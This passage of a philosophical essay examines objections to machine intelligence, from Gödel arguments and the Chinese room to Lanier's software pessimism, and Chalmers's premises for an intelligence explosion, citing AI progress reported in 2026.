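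Some critics reject the premise. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, Awret (2012) reports that the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denied that anyone could simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objected that a brain is inseparable from its surroundings. Chalmers replied to Heylighen that engineers could simulate the surroundings too, and to Plotnitsky that he had allowed centuries for the work. His "seat-of-the-pants estimates" were that scientists would be able to simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by 2100, whatever else mattered inside the neurons and in the brain's overall layout a century later, and the body and environment a century after that.

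Their caution may be warranted. In October 2024 an international team published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also does not show how the connections change as the animal learns.

Chalmers has a second argument that does not involve copying a brain. Evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Drexler had argued in the same way from ribosomes to assemblers. But evolution may have been extremely lucky in producing intelligence. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in the same symposium that even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wondered about it would live on such a planet. The existence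 of humans therefore does not show that intelligence evolves easily. Octopuses are better evidence, because they became clever largely independently of vertebrates. Chalmers accepted that these doubts were serious enough to make the emulation argument his main one.

### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he could show that premise 1 was false. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, relied on a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. His argument goes as follows:

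1. A machine works by definite rules, so it corresponds to a formal system. Whatever the machine can establish about arithmetic corresponds to something that the system can prove.
2. The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system capable of simple arithmetic, a formula that means "this formula is unprovable in the system".
3. If the system could prove this formula, it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove it, and so the formula is true.
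4. A person can follow this reasoning and see that the formula is true, but the machine cannot produce it as a truth.
5. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

An engineer might respond by adding the missing formula to the machine's axioms. But that makes a different machine with its own Gödel formula, so Lucas can repeat the argument.

The problem with step 4 is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that the formula is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. To conclude that the formula is true, the person must also know that the system is consistent. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) points out that a system able to capture human reasoning might be as complicated as the brain. There is no reason to think anyone could examine such a system and see that it was consistent. A human could therefore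 be a machine that cannot recognise its own Gödel formula as true.

Lucas had anticipated doubts about consistency. He argued that people make mistakes but reject contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent system can prove anything. This is a fair reason to think human reasoning is broadly consistent. But someone could be confident of that and still not recognise a description of their own reasoning in billions of lines of code.

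In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Roger Penrose offered an argument that does not require anyone to inspect the system. Chalmers simplifies it roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system, F, captures every method by which a mathematician can establish mathematical truths. In short, the mathematician is F.
2. Mathematicians trust their own methods, so this one must conclude that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. A larger system, F′, which consists of F and the extra statement "I am F", must then be sound too.
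3. It follows that the Gödel formula of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that formula.
5. But the mathematician has just worked out that it is true, using only F and the supposition "I am F", which is all that F′ contains.
6. This is a contradiction, so the mathematician is not F. The same reasoning applies to any other system.

Chalmers thought this was much better than the earlier arguments, but he blamed the contradiction on step 2, where the mathematician is certain of being sound. With help from a fellow commentator, Daryl McCullough, he constructed a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". Reasoners who are certain of their own soundness can work out that believing the sentence would make it false, so they conclude that they don't believe it. But that is what the sentence says, so they now believe it and have contradicted themselves. This argument doesn't assume that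 the reasoner is a computer, so Chalmers concluded that Penrose was wrong to blame the contradiction on computation when it came from the reasoner's certainty of being sound.

Penrose (1996) replied that self-trust is harmless if it covers only statements of the form "this computation will never finish." His argument uses only such statements, and Chalmers's troublesome sentence is not one of them. This is a reasonable answer to Chalmers, but it does not show that the original argument works. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Peter Koellner (2018) built a formal theory of truth and provability to test the original argument and found that it failed there.

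Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, a machine that could never recognise its own Gödel formula as true might still design microchips or plan a war. Penrose's claim is about an ideal, the truths that mathematicians could recognise in principle with unlimited time to correct their errors. He conceded that actual mathematicians might be computational even if this ideal was not, though he found it hard to see how they could then come so close to it. Lucas conceded more, expecting machines to outdo human minds in many ways and describing the question they could not answer as "rather niggling". He was trying to show that minds differ from machines, whichever was superior.

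Lucas even allowed that a sufficiently complicated artefact might "begin to have a mind of its own" and answer the Gödel question correctly. He would have said that its makers had created a mind, and that there were now two ways of bringing minds into the world, but he would have refused to call it a machine. The name matters little to a forecaster worried about what the artefact might do.

### Dreyfus on rules and skill

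Hubert Dreyfus made a more practical objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Most AI researchers at the time were trying to write down human knowledge as symbols and rules. *Existential phenomenology and cognitive science* (1996) describes two of the assumptions Dreyfus attacked: that the mind works like a digital computer manipulating symbols, and that a program could at least express human thought in a formal way. Dreyfus thought that skilled people mostly act without consulting rules. An experienced driver slows for a child near the kerb but not for a parked car. A programmer could write a rule for this, but would need another rule about when to apply the first, and so on without end.

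Dreyfus did not base this on any doubt that the brain is physical. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, a later edition of the book, he says that the brain is "clearly a physical object".

Chalmers answered that engineers could build systems that don't rely on symbols, and he has turned out to be right. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, an article by Hubert and his brother Stuart, describes how early computer scientists split between those who wanted to manipulate symbols and those who wanted to imitate networks of neurons. The leading AI systems of 2026 descend from the second approach. They learn from enormous numbers of examples, without anyone writing their knowledge down for them. A computer running one of these networks still follows rules, but the rules are for arithmetic on large tables of numbers, and none of them is about children or kerbs. Dreyfus was largely right that common sense is difficult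 to write down as rules. He also suspected that a network would need something like a human body and upbringing to generalise as people do, but language models have already gone much further without either than that would suggest.

### The Chinese room

John Searle's objection concerns premise 3. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) discusses a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one example, a restaurant serves a man a burnt hamburger and he storms out without paying. A program of this kind could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story does not mention whether he ate it. Some researchers thought that such a program literally understood the story.

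Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with a story in Chinese and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions, also in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which are excellent answers to the questions. He is doing everything that a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

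Critics usually reply that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, he argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Other critics proposed a program that simulates every neural firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined a man producing the same pattern by turning valves in a huge network of water pipes, and thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand a story.

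It isn't clear how reliable these reactions are. Daniel Dennett has long complained that the example works by discouraging people from imagining the program in enough detail. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does about 200 billion arithmetic operations to produce one word or piece of a word. A person doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years. Nobody has useful intuitions about what such a process could understand if it were sped up to the pace of conversation. This weakens Searle's argument but doesn't show that the room understands anything.

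Searle believed that a machine could think, because humans are "precisely such machines". He thought that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like a human one would think, and that some quite different chemistry might too, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. He denied only that running the right program is enough to make a machine think. In his view, simulating a brain doesn't produce thought, just as simulating a fire doesn't burn anything.

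### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that behaving intelligently is all there is to being intelligent. He started with the Turing test, but because its judges are sometimes easy to fool, he considered a stricter definition that doesn't depend on them, under which a system is intelligent if it would respond sensibly to anything anyone might say to it.

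He then described a machine that would meet this definition. Programmers would list every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store the list in the machine. Whenever someone typed a remark, the machine would search for a conversation that began with everything said so far and print the next line. It would do as well as an intelligent person, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its answers. He did not think the method had to be the human one, and was willing to call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked very differently.

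Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agreed that the machine was unintelligent, but thought this was a fact about its linguistic behaviour. It resembles a man who courts someone with poetry that a friend whispers to him.

Either way, nobody will ever build Block's machine. If a judge could choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, there would be 10⁸¹ possible sequences after 27 turns, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real machine that converses well for an hour must use a method that needs far less storage than looking up complete conversations. Block's example matters for how we define intelligence, but it gives forecasters no reason to expect less capable machines.

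### Seth on living bodies

Two recent objections come from writers who also regard the mind as part of nature. In *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues that consciousness may depend on being alive. Searle called his own position "biological naturalism", and Seth's version has more biological detail. Computer designers separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on many machines. Brains can't be divided this way, because a neuron's activity changes its structure and chemistry, which in turn affect its later activity. Seth also thinks that the brain's most basic job is to predict and regulate the state of the body, and that experience grows out of this process of staying alive. If so, a simulated brain might not be conscious.

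This view of consciousness is possible, though the evidence for it is indirect. All known conscious beings are alive, but they also share many other features, so this does not show which features matter. Seth says explicitly that intelligence and consciousness can each exist without the other, and he sees no problem with the idea that AI systems will keep becoming more capable without experiencing anything.

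### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, make a claim about capability in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, which first appeared in 2022 and had a second edition in 2025. They have no objection to a material mind. Their argument has two main premises:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and the rest of the central nervous system.
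2. Nobody can model systems of this kind mathematically in a way that would let them operate inside a computer.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that an artificial general intelligence that matches human intelligence is mathematically impossible. They use "complex system" to mean one that exchanges energy with its surroundings, whose parts and the relations between them keep changing, and whose behaviour depends on context in ways that no fixed set of equations can cover. They argue that learning from data does not solve the problem, because data on the system's past behaviour may not represent what it will do next. Human conversation is one of their main examples.

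The second premise is plausible if modelling a system means predicting exactly what it will do. Forecasters cannot predict the weather on a given day three months ahead, and nobody can predict what a friend will say at dinner next year. But an emulation in Chalmers's sense has to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour. A climate model can generate realistic storms without getting the date of any real storm right, and an artificial physicist could do good physics without saying what Einstein would have said. Machines might also become intelligent without modelling a brain, since evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it. Conversation was also a poor example, because language models became fluent at it soon after the first edition appeared.

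### Materialism without computationalism

These thinkers all regard the brain as a physical system, but they disagree about what follows for programs:

| | Could a program match human abilities? | Would running it be enough for a mind? |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Yes | Yes |
| Searle | Yes, at least for the sake of argument | No |
| Seth | Possibly | Probably not, if consciousness is part of having a mind |
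| Penrose | No | No |
| Landgrebe and Smith | No | No |

Penrose recalls that as a student in Cambridge he was close to believing in strong AI, the view that a suitable program would literally have a mind, and was as "rationalistic" and "atheistic" as anyone. He changed his mind about strong AI in 1952 or 1953, after hearing about Gödel's theorem in a course on logic. He still believed in scientific method, but came to think that physics must contain something that no computer can calculate. Whether or not Penrose was right, his position and Searle's are both coherent, so a materialist can consistently reject computationalism.

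### Intelligence defined by behaviour

Chalmers measures intelligence only by behaviour, which lets him set aside Seth's doubts about machine experience and Searle's about machine understanding, since neither concerns what a machine can do. Block would object that this gets the nature of intelligence wrong, but a forecaster could avoid the word "intelligence" and refer to the ability to write programs or do science.

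Objections survive this move only if they predict that machines will fail at something. Penrose predicts this, as do Landgrebe and Smith and the cognitive scientist J. Mark Bishop. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, Bishop combines Searle's argument with Penrose's and his own argument against machine consciousness. He concludes that a person working with an AI system will always be more powerful than the system alone. Chess is a small test of this claim. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, strong players with computers could beat computers playing alone. The programs then improved so much that human advice is now more likely to hurt than to help. Chess is a narrow game and other work may be different, but a human partner evidently does not always add something.

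However, the move only supports the conclusion that machines can act intelligently, and leaves open whether they can have experiences. Someone who, like Moravec, is content for machines to replace people needs an answer to that question, but someone who only fears that machines will take over does not.

### From possible machines to real ones

Even if all the objections fail, the emulation argument shows only that people could build a thinking machine if they gained the ability and used it. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The Human Brain Project, which he helped to found, ran from 2013 to 2023 with European Union support. It had the money and motivation but did not produce a simulated human brain, because researchers lacked the knowledge.

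Engineers built capable AI without emulating a brain, perhaps partly for commercial reasons. A company can sell a program that translates badly and use the revenue to develop a better one, but there is no market for a partly emulated brain. Materialism implies both that brains are physical and that translation is a physical process, so a materialist in 2010 could not have deduced from it which project would succeed first. Chalmers said that year that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance by 2100.

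By late 2026, AI systems were solving problems that had defeated human experts for decades. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured a particular limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported that month. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding the shortest set of links that connects all the points of a network. The method makes no random choices, and the number of steps it takes is proportional to the network's size. Computer scientists had sought such a method for decades. The three researchers verified and simplified the work, but Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated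 by AI".

Neither result contradicts Lucas, since a machine can prove many theorems without proving its own Gödel formula. But the results make it very hard to maintain that original mathematics requires an ability no computer has. They are also awkward for Landgrebe and Smith, who would have to say that such discoveries do not need the kind of intelligence they had in mind. A defender of either view can still point to tasks that machines do badly, such as housework. These systems are not human-level in every respect, but they are strongest at intellectual work, which makes up most of the work of designing better machines.

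In 1965, or even in 2000, someone who asked whether a machine could ever do original intellectual work had little to go on except general views about minds and brains, and materialism was a good reason to say yes. Someone asking in 2026 can look at the proofs. A dualist who reads them has the same evidence as a materialist, and should be about as confident that capable machines are possible. The evidence may even support materialism a little, since Descartes's prediction about conversation, one of the more testable claims a dualist has made about machines, turned out to be wrong.

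## Whether faster computers bring smarter software

Lanier suggested that the forecast might be flawed because believers had confused ideal computers with real ones. An ideal computer follows its program exactly and has all the time and memory it needs, while a real computer runs programs that people wrote in a hurry, on top of older programs that other people wrote for other purposes. Lanier asked readers to judge this argument separately from his views on experience and evolution. He thought that if the forecast had any credibility, the most important question about the future of mankind was whether software has to be so unwieldy.

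### Brittleness and lock-in

Lanier called software brittle because it "breaks before it bends". A car with a worn bearing gets noisy long before it stops, but one unexpected number can stop a program at once. In June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch because its guidance program tried to store a number in a space too small for it. The engineers had taken that part of the program from the slower Ariane 4, where the number had always fitted.

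Legacy code is old code that newer programs still rely on. It becomes harder to replace as more programs rely on it, an effect Lanier called lock-in. He had hated the UNIX operating system in the 1970s and was dismayed in 2000 to find the industry placing its hopes in Linux, a free system with much the same design. Lock-in is worst in large programs, because any two parts may turn out to be incompatible. Increasing the number of parts from 10 to 100 raises the number of pairs that could clash from 45 to 4,950.

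Lanier thought that faster processors made all this worse. Companies rush out new versions of their software to take advantage of each new chip, so programmers have little time to make their code easy for the next person to change. He suspected that some of these problems would persist even if machines wrote the code, since planning ahead would still take time and money.

### Tasks that outgrow the hardware

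In many tasks, the work also grows faster than the data. Suppose a program looks for duplicate photographs by comparing every photograph with every other. A collection of 1,000 photographs contains about 500,000 pairs, and a collection of a million contains about 500 billion. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of photographs, so a thousand times as many photographs means about a million times as many comparisons. On a computer a thousand times faster, the search would still take about a thousand times as long, so one that used to take a minute would take almost 17 hours.

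A better method can avoid this. The program could compute a short code for each photograph, so that identical photographs get identical codes, and then sort the codes to bring duplicates together. Sorting a million codes takes roughly 2,000 times as many steps as sorting a thousand, so on the faster computer the job takes only about twice as long as before. But someone has to think of the method, and for some problems nobody has found a fast one. Lanier saw no evidence that faster hardware could overcome these difficulties "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

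Lanier's own example was a program that indexed the files on his laptop. Around 1990 it took an hour, and by 2000 it had to run overnight on a much faster machine. Part of the reason was that disks had grown faster than the connections that carried their data. The example is weak evidence that software was getting worse. If, hypothetically, the new disk held 100 times as many files and the job took ten times as long, the laptop was indexing ten times as many files an hour. Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replied that computers respond slowly because users keep demanding more of them, and he invited Lanier to do modern work on a fifteen-year-old machine.

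Some of Lanier's colleagues hoped to get around the slow parts of software with a neural network, a program that learns from examples. They imagined it running on Linux and growing until it had a flash of insight and rewrote the operating system. Lanier answered that software and living things both consist of layers, and that in every case he knew of, a layer that could change quickly could not change much. Germs, for example, soon adapt to a new drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls.

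Lanier also doubted that a program capable of starting an intelligence explosion would evolve by itself. Researchers had been trying to evolve software for more than a decade and had produced some impressive isolated results, but Lanier saw nothing that improved software in general.

If hardware kept improving while software stayed mediocre, he expected a "planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would work at keeping computers running. But he also thought bad software would keep dangerous technologies difficult and expensive, so he considered the most maddening features of computers humanity's best insurance for long-term survival.

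### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil thought that Lanier was too close to the day's engineering problems to see the trend. Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next. In a piece on Edge, he gave computers as an example. Engineers designed the first ones with pencil and paper, but half a century later they chose high-level settings and computers worked out twelve levels of the design.

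Kurzweil argued that computing improves exponentially through a series of technologies, each of which follows an S-curve: progress is slow at first, then very fast, then slow again as the technology nears its limits. Engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller and still keep a vacuum inside. Transistors then began a new S-curve, and integrated circuits began another. Over a long enough period, these curves together look like one smooth exponential. If each of five technologies makes computing 100 times cheaper before it stalls, the five together make it 10 billion times cheaper. *Where will technology lead us?* (Kurzweil, 2002) describes plotting 49 famous computing devices from the previous hundred years and finding that the growth had continued from one kind of hardware to the next.

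Computing power can keep growing exponentially only if a new technology arrives each time an old one reaches its limits. If transistors had arrived twenty years later, computers would have improved little for much of that time. Kurzweil expected engineers to search harder for a new technology as the old one approached its limits. This is reasonable, since companies will pay more for a replacement once they can no longer improve what they have. But the search can succeed only if physics allows a replacement, and past successes don't establish that it does.

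Kurzweil also applied the law to technical change as a whole. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he predicted that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the current rate, assuming that the rate doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice today's rate, the next at four times and so on, the ten decades contain 20,460 years of progress. The sum is correct, but there is no agreed way to measure a year of progress, whereas anyone can check the price of a calculation.

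### Lanier's postscript

Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, made a similar complaint about one of Kurzweil's slides, which put the burst of animal evolution in the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, on the same curve as modern inventions. Lanier wondered whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curve he wanted. A pessimist could choose Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the then-recent failures on Mars, and conclude that space exploration was winding down.

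Lanier also argued that genuine exponential trends come to an end. An arms race probably made the dinosaurs bigger, but their growth eventually stopped. In 1966 Time magazine extended the trends in automation and predicted that by 2000 nobody in America would work for a living. Productivity did keep rising, but people kept their jobs. Lanier suggested reasons such as growing inequality and the work ethic's influence on laws and habits.

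Kurzweil replied that a single wrong forecast doesn't discredit every trend, and that his curve became clearer as he added more computers to it. He thought dinosaurs were a poor comparison because a larger animal is not always better off, whereas cheaper computing is always an advantage.

Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting cheaper, although the price has fallen more slowly than he predicted. Lanier is more convincing about the history of life and technology. People know recent events in much more detail than distant ones, so almost any list of milestones will bunch up towards the present. Nor does a technology always improve because the improvement would be useful. Passengers would like faster aircraft, but ordinary airliners in 2026 fly no faster than those of the 1970s, and the supersonic Concorde retired in 2003. Kurzweil attributed the slowdown in transport to better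 communication, which he said had met much of the need to travel, but airlines carried about 4.5 billion passengers in 2019, more than twice as many as in 2001.

### Kurzweil's plan for the software

Even a perfect record on hardware would not answer Lanier's complaint about software, so Kurzweil addressed software separately. He accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulty of today's work. He recalled that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of the human genome doubted that anyone could finish it in 15 years. The job would have taken 10,000 years at that pace, but takes about 14 if output doubles every year.

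Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of software development doubles about every six years. Three or four of his programmers could do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. But he put the doubling time for hardware at about one year. At those rates, over 24 years software productivity would grow 16-fold, while hardware would become nearly 17 million times better for the same price. Kurzweil's own figures therefore support Lanier's claim that software was falling behind.

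Kurzweil expected researchers to close the gap by copying the brain's methods, though he acknowledged that other routes were possible. The researcher Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing, and a speech recognition system that used his models could pick out one speaker against background noise. Kurzweil predicted that scientists would have detailed models of all the brain's several hundred regions within 30 years, which he considered a conservative guess.

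He did not expect the resulting software to be hopelessly brittle, because much of it would organise itself. He cited the genome as evidence that this can work. By his estimate it holds only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word, while a description of the brain's connections would need a million times as much. The genes therefore cannot specify every connection. They set up a process in which connections form partly at random and experience then adjusts them.

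### Programs that learn

Engineers built the AI systems of 2026 without a detailed model of the brain, so Kurzweil was wrong about where most of the software would come from, but he was right about self-organisation. To train a language model, engineers start with a network full of random numbers and have it predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a passage of text. The computer then calculates which way to nudge each number to improve the prediction slightly, makes these changes and moves on to the next passage, through trillions of words.

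Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes out of a fairly simple training process, instead of designing something from scratch. This largely avoids Lanier's objection that nobody could write the first intelligent program, because people wrote the training method and the abilities came from applying it to an enormous amount of text.

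Pachocki's figures are also relevant to Lanier's complaint that Kurzweil ignored the difference between quantity and quality. The error OpenAI's models make when predicting unseen text fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and was below 0.8 by late 2026. These changes are modest, but GPT-3.5 could hold a conversation, GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, and the newest models have transformed mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki stresses that nobody could be sure in advance that those abilities would appear at those error levels.

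The same history counts against Lanier's rule about layers. Most large AI systems run on Linux, which still has the basic design he disliked. In less than ten years, the networks running on it have gone from models that could barely write a coherent paragraph to ones that prove new theorems. The fast-changing layer changed a great deal, even though the slow layer beneath it stayed much the same.

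Faster computers made this possible, but much of the improvement came from better methods. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published some of his company's data on training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan reported that most of the Claude models released that year had needed fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, including some that set new records, and he credited rapid progress in algorithms. He also compared three earlier Claude models that predicted text about equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. He used them to show how much a model can gain from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour succeeds at a task.

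*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so developers can reach the same level of ability with a sixth of the computing power. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every five months, while Lanier gave a doubling time of 18 months for hardware and Kurzweil gave six years for programmers' productivity. The three figures measure different things, but in AI, at least, software has not lagged behind hardware. Speed still matters, partly because researchers need it to test new algorithms, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

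Lanier had said only that hardware would not be enough without unforeseen intellectual achievements. Some of those achievements followed, such as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. His claim was correct as he worded it but a poor guide to what would happen. Kurzweil can also point to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to models trained to reason in steps. This looks like a new S-curve starting before the old one had flattened.

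### Code written by AI

Lanier wrote that computers would not become "virtuoso engineers" if the next half century of software resembled the last. Twenty-six years later, AI systems do much of the engineering at the companies that build them. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports from Anthropic's stock market filing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. In the third quarter of that year, Anthropic's daily code output per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

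AI models can also complete longer tasks than before. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes estimates by the research group METR, which measures the length of a programming task by how long it takes a human. METR estimated that GPT-3.5 could complete tasks of about 30 seconds and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, tasks of about 12 hours, although the true figure for Opus 4.6 might be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Lee cautions that such tests use self-contained tasks with clear goals, while real projects often involve other people and changing goals.

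Lanier thought that programs became more brittle as they grew, so he would not have welcomed 45 times as much code for its own sake. Infobae points out that Anthropic did not define a "contribution" or give the share of Claude's code that is used without human changes. The amount of code also does not show how easy it will be to change later, and Lanier suspected that code would remain hard to change even if machines wrote it.

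Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how quickly AI models have become better at finding flaws in existing software. Anthropic gave its models the source code of older programs containing 21 known bugs, without telling them which rules the programs were breaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The newer models recognised some of the older bugs from their training, which probably helped them, but on the nine bugs that no model recognised, the three models found zero, one and five respectively. The tests also turned up 316 other bugs in the same programs, including 127 that the maintainers had neither fixed nor known about. In separate work, the researchers found unknown flaws in macOS, in part of Linux and in the compiler for Rust, a language that programmers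 often choose for its safety.

These results weaken Lanier's argument that bad software protects people. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) warns that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. A hostile machine that could do this might be dangerous even if its own programs had flaws.

AI can also make software less brittle. Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, had Claude write mathematical proofs about 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that many programs share. Claude turned existing tests into exact statements of what the code must never do and proved them, and a separate program checked the proofs. A proof can cover every input up to a given size, whereas a test tries only some of the possible inputs. Experts could already write such proofs by hand, but they took 20 person-years to verify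 seL4, the core of one small operating system.

The guarantees cover only the stated properties of programs that do one thing at a time on one family of processors, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, adds that somebody must first specify how a program should behave, and that designers cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once people use it. A program guaranteed not to crash may still do something nobody wanted.

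The largest example of error-free code comes from mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof fills about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language whose checker rejects any gap in the logic, and the checker accepted all of it. AI models are statistical and tolerate errors, while the checker is completely literal, so the strictness that Lanier complained about became useful for catching the model's mistakes. Lanier doubted that anyone could make complex software that was "reliable but modifiable". Proofs like this one help more with reliability than with modifiability, because a finished proof never has to change.

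### What the brain adds to the argument

A materialist can take either side in this dispute, because the dispute is about engineering. But materialism helps Kurzweil on one point, the amount of computation that intelligence requires. Kurzweil noted that the brain works in real time with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits. If the brain is a physical system that does all of a person's thinking, then some arrangement of slow parts can think at human level without needing an unmanageable amount of computation. A dualist who believes that the soul does part of the thinking cannot draw that conclusion. However, the brain is evidence only about human-level intelligence, and does not show how steeply the required computation would rise for a machine to become far more intelligent than that.

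## Whether human-level machines would set off an intelligence explosion

One machine as intelligent as an average person would not amount to an intelligence explosion. Its successors would have to be more intelligent than anyone alive, and their successors far more intelligent again. Chalmers gives each of these steps its own premise. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. After the emulation argument, his case continues:

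1. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

He calls these the extension premise and the amplification premise.

### From AI to AI+

Chalmers's case for the extension premise depends on how engineers build the first AI. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Most software is extendible. Engineers who get AI by training a network can probably train a larger one, or find a better learning algorithm. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't produce a genius by improving the method.

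Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either. A perfect emulation of an average brain has only average intelligence, and improving the emulation just makes it more faithful. This is a problem for Lanier's inference, because the emulation argument is the one that relies most on the mind being material. Chalmers expected emulations to help indirectly, because researchers could run them on faster hardware or experiment with changes to them. The engineers of the 2020s instead got capable AI from machine learning, and they have extended that method many times.

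Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the limit of intelligence, though a critic could still say that it has, or that people can't build minds smarter than their own. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and neither constraint applies to a data centre. Chess programs passed the best human players long ago, so the human level is not a general barrier, but we can't tell from chess alone how much room there is above it in other fields.

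### From AI+ to AI++

The amplification premise is Good's argument in a more careful form. Chalmers reasons roughly as follows:

1. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and let AI₀ be its creator. AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by some ratio, say 10 percent.
2. A system that is 10 percent more intelligent than its creator can create a system at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself.
3. Absent defeaters, AI₁ will therefore create AI₂, which will create AI₃, and so on.
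4. Enough increases of 10 percent add up to superintelligence.

Step 2 relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. It only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

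Chalmers considers this the most promising place to resist the argument. Suppose the first increase in intelligence is 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent, and so on forever. Every machine is then more intelligent than its creator, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent. So machines could keep creating better machines without causing an explosion.

His main reason for expecting proportionate gains is that small differences in ability can have large effects. He compares Alan Turing with an average person. The gap between them was small compared with the gap between a human and a mouse, but Turing helped invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. The example is suggestive, but Turing was working in a new field, where some of the greatest ideas had not yet been found. A person as able as Turing who joined a chip company today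 would probably change computing much less.

The thesis also depends on how people measure intelligence. Chalmers points out that if it is true on one scale, it will almost certainly be false on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to scales that roughly match the ordinary meaning of intelligence, which leaves much room for disagreement.

### The speed explosion

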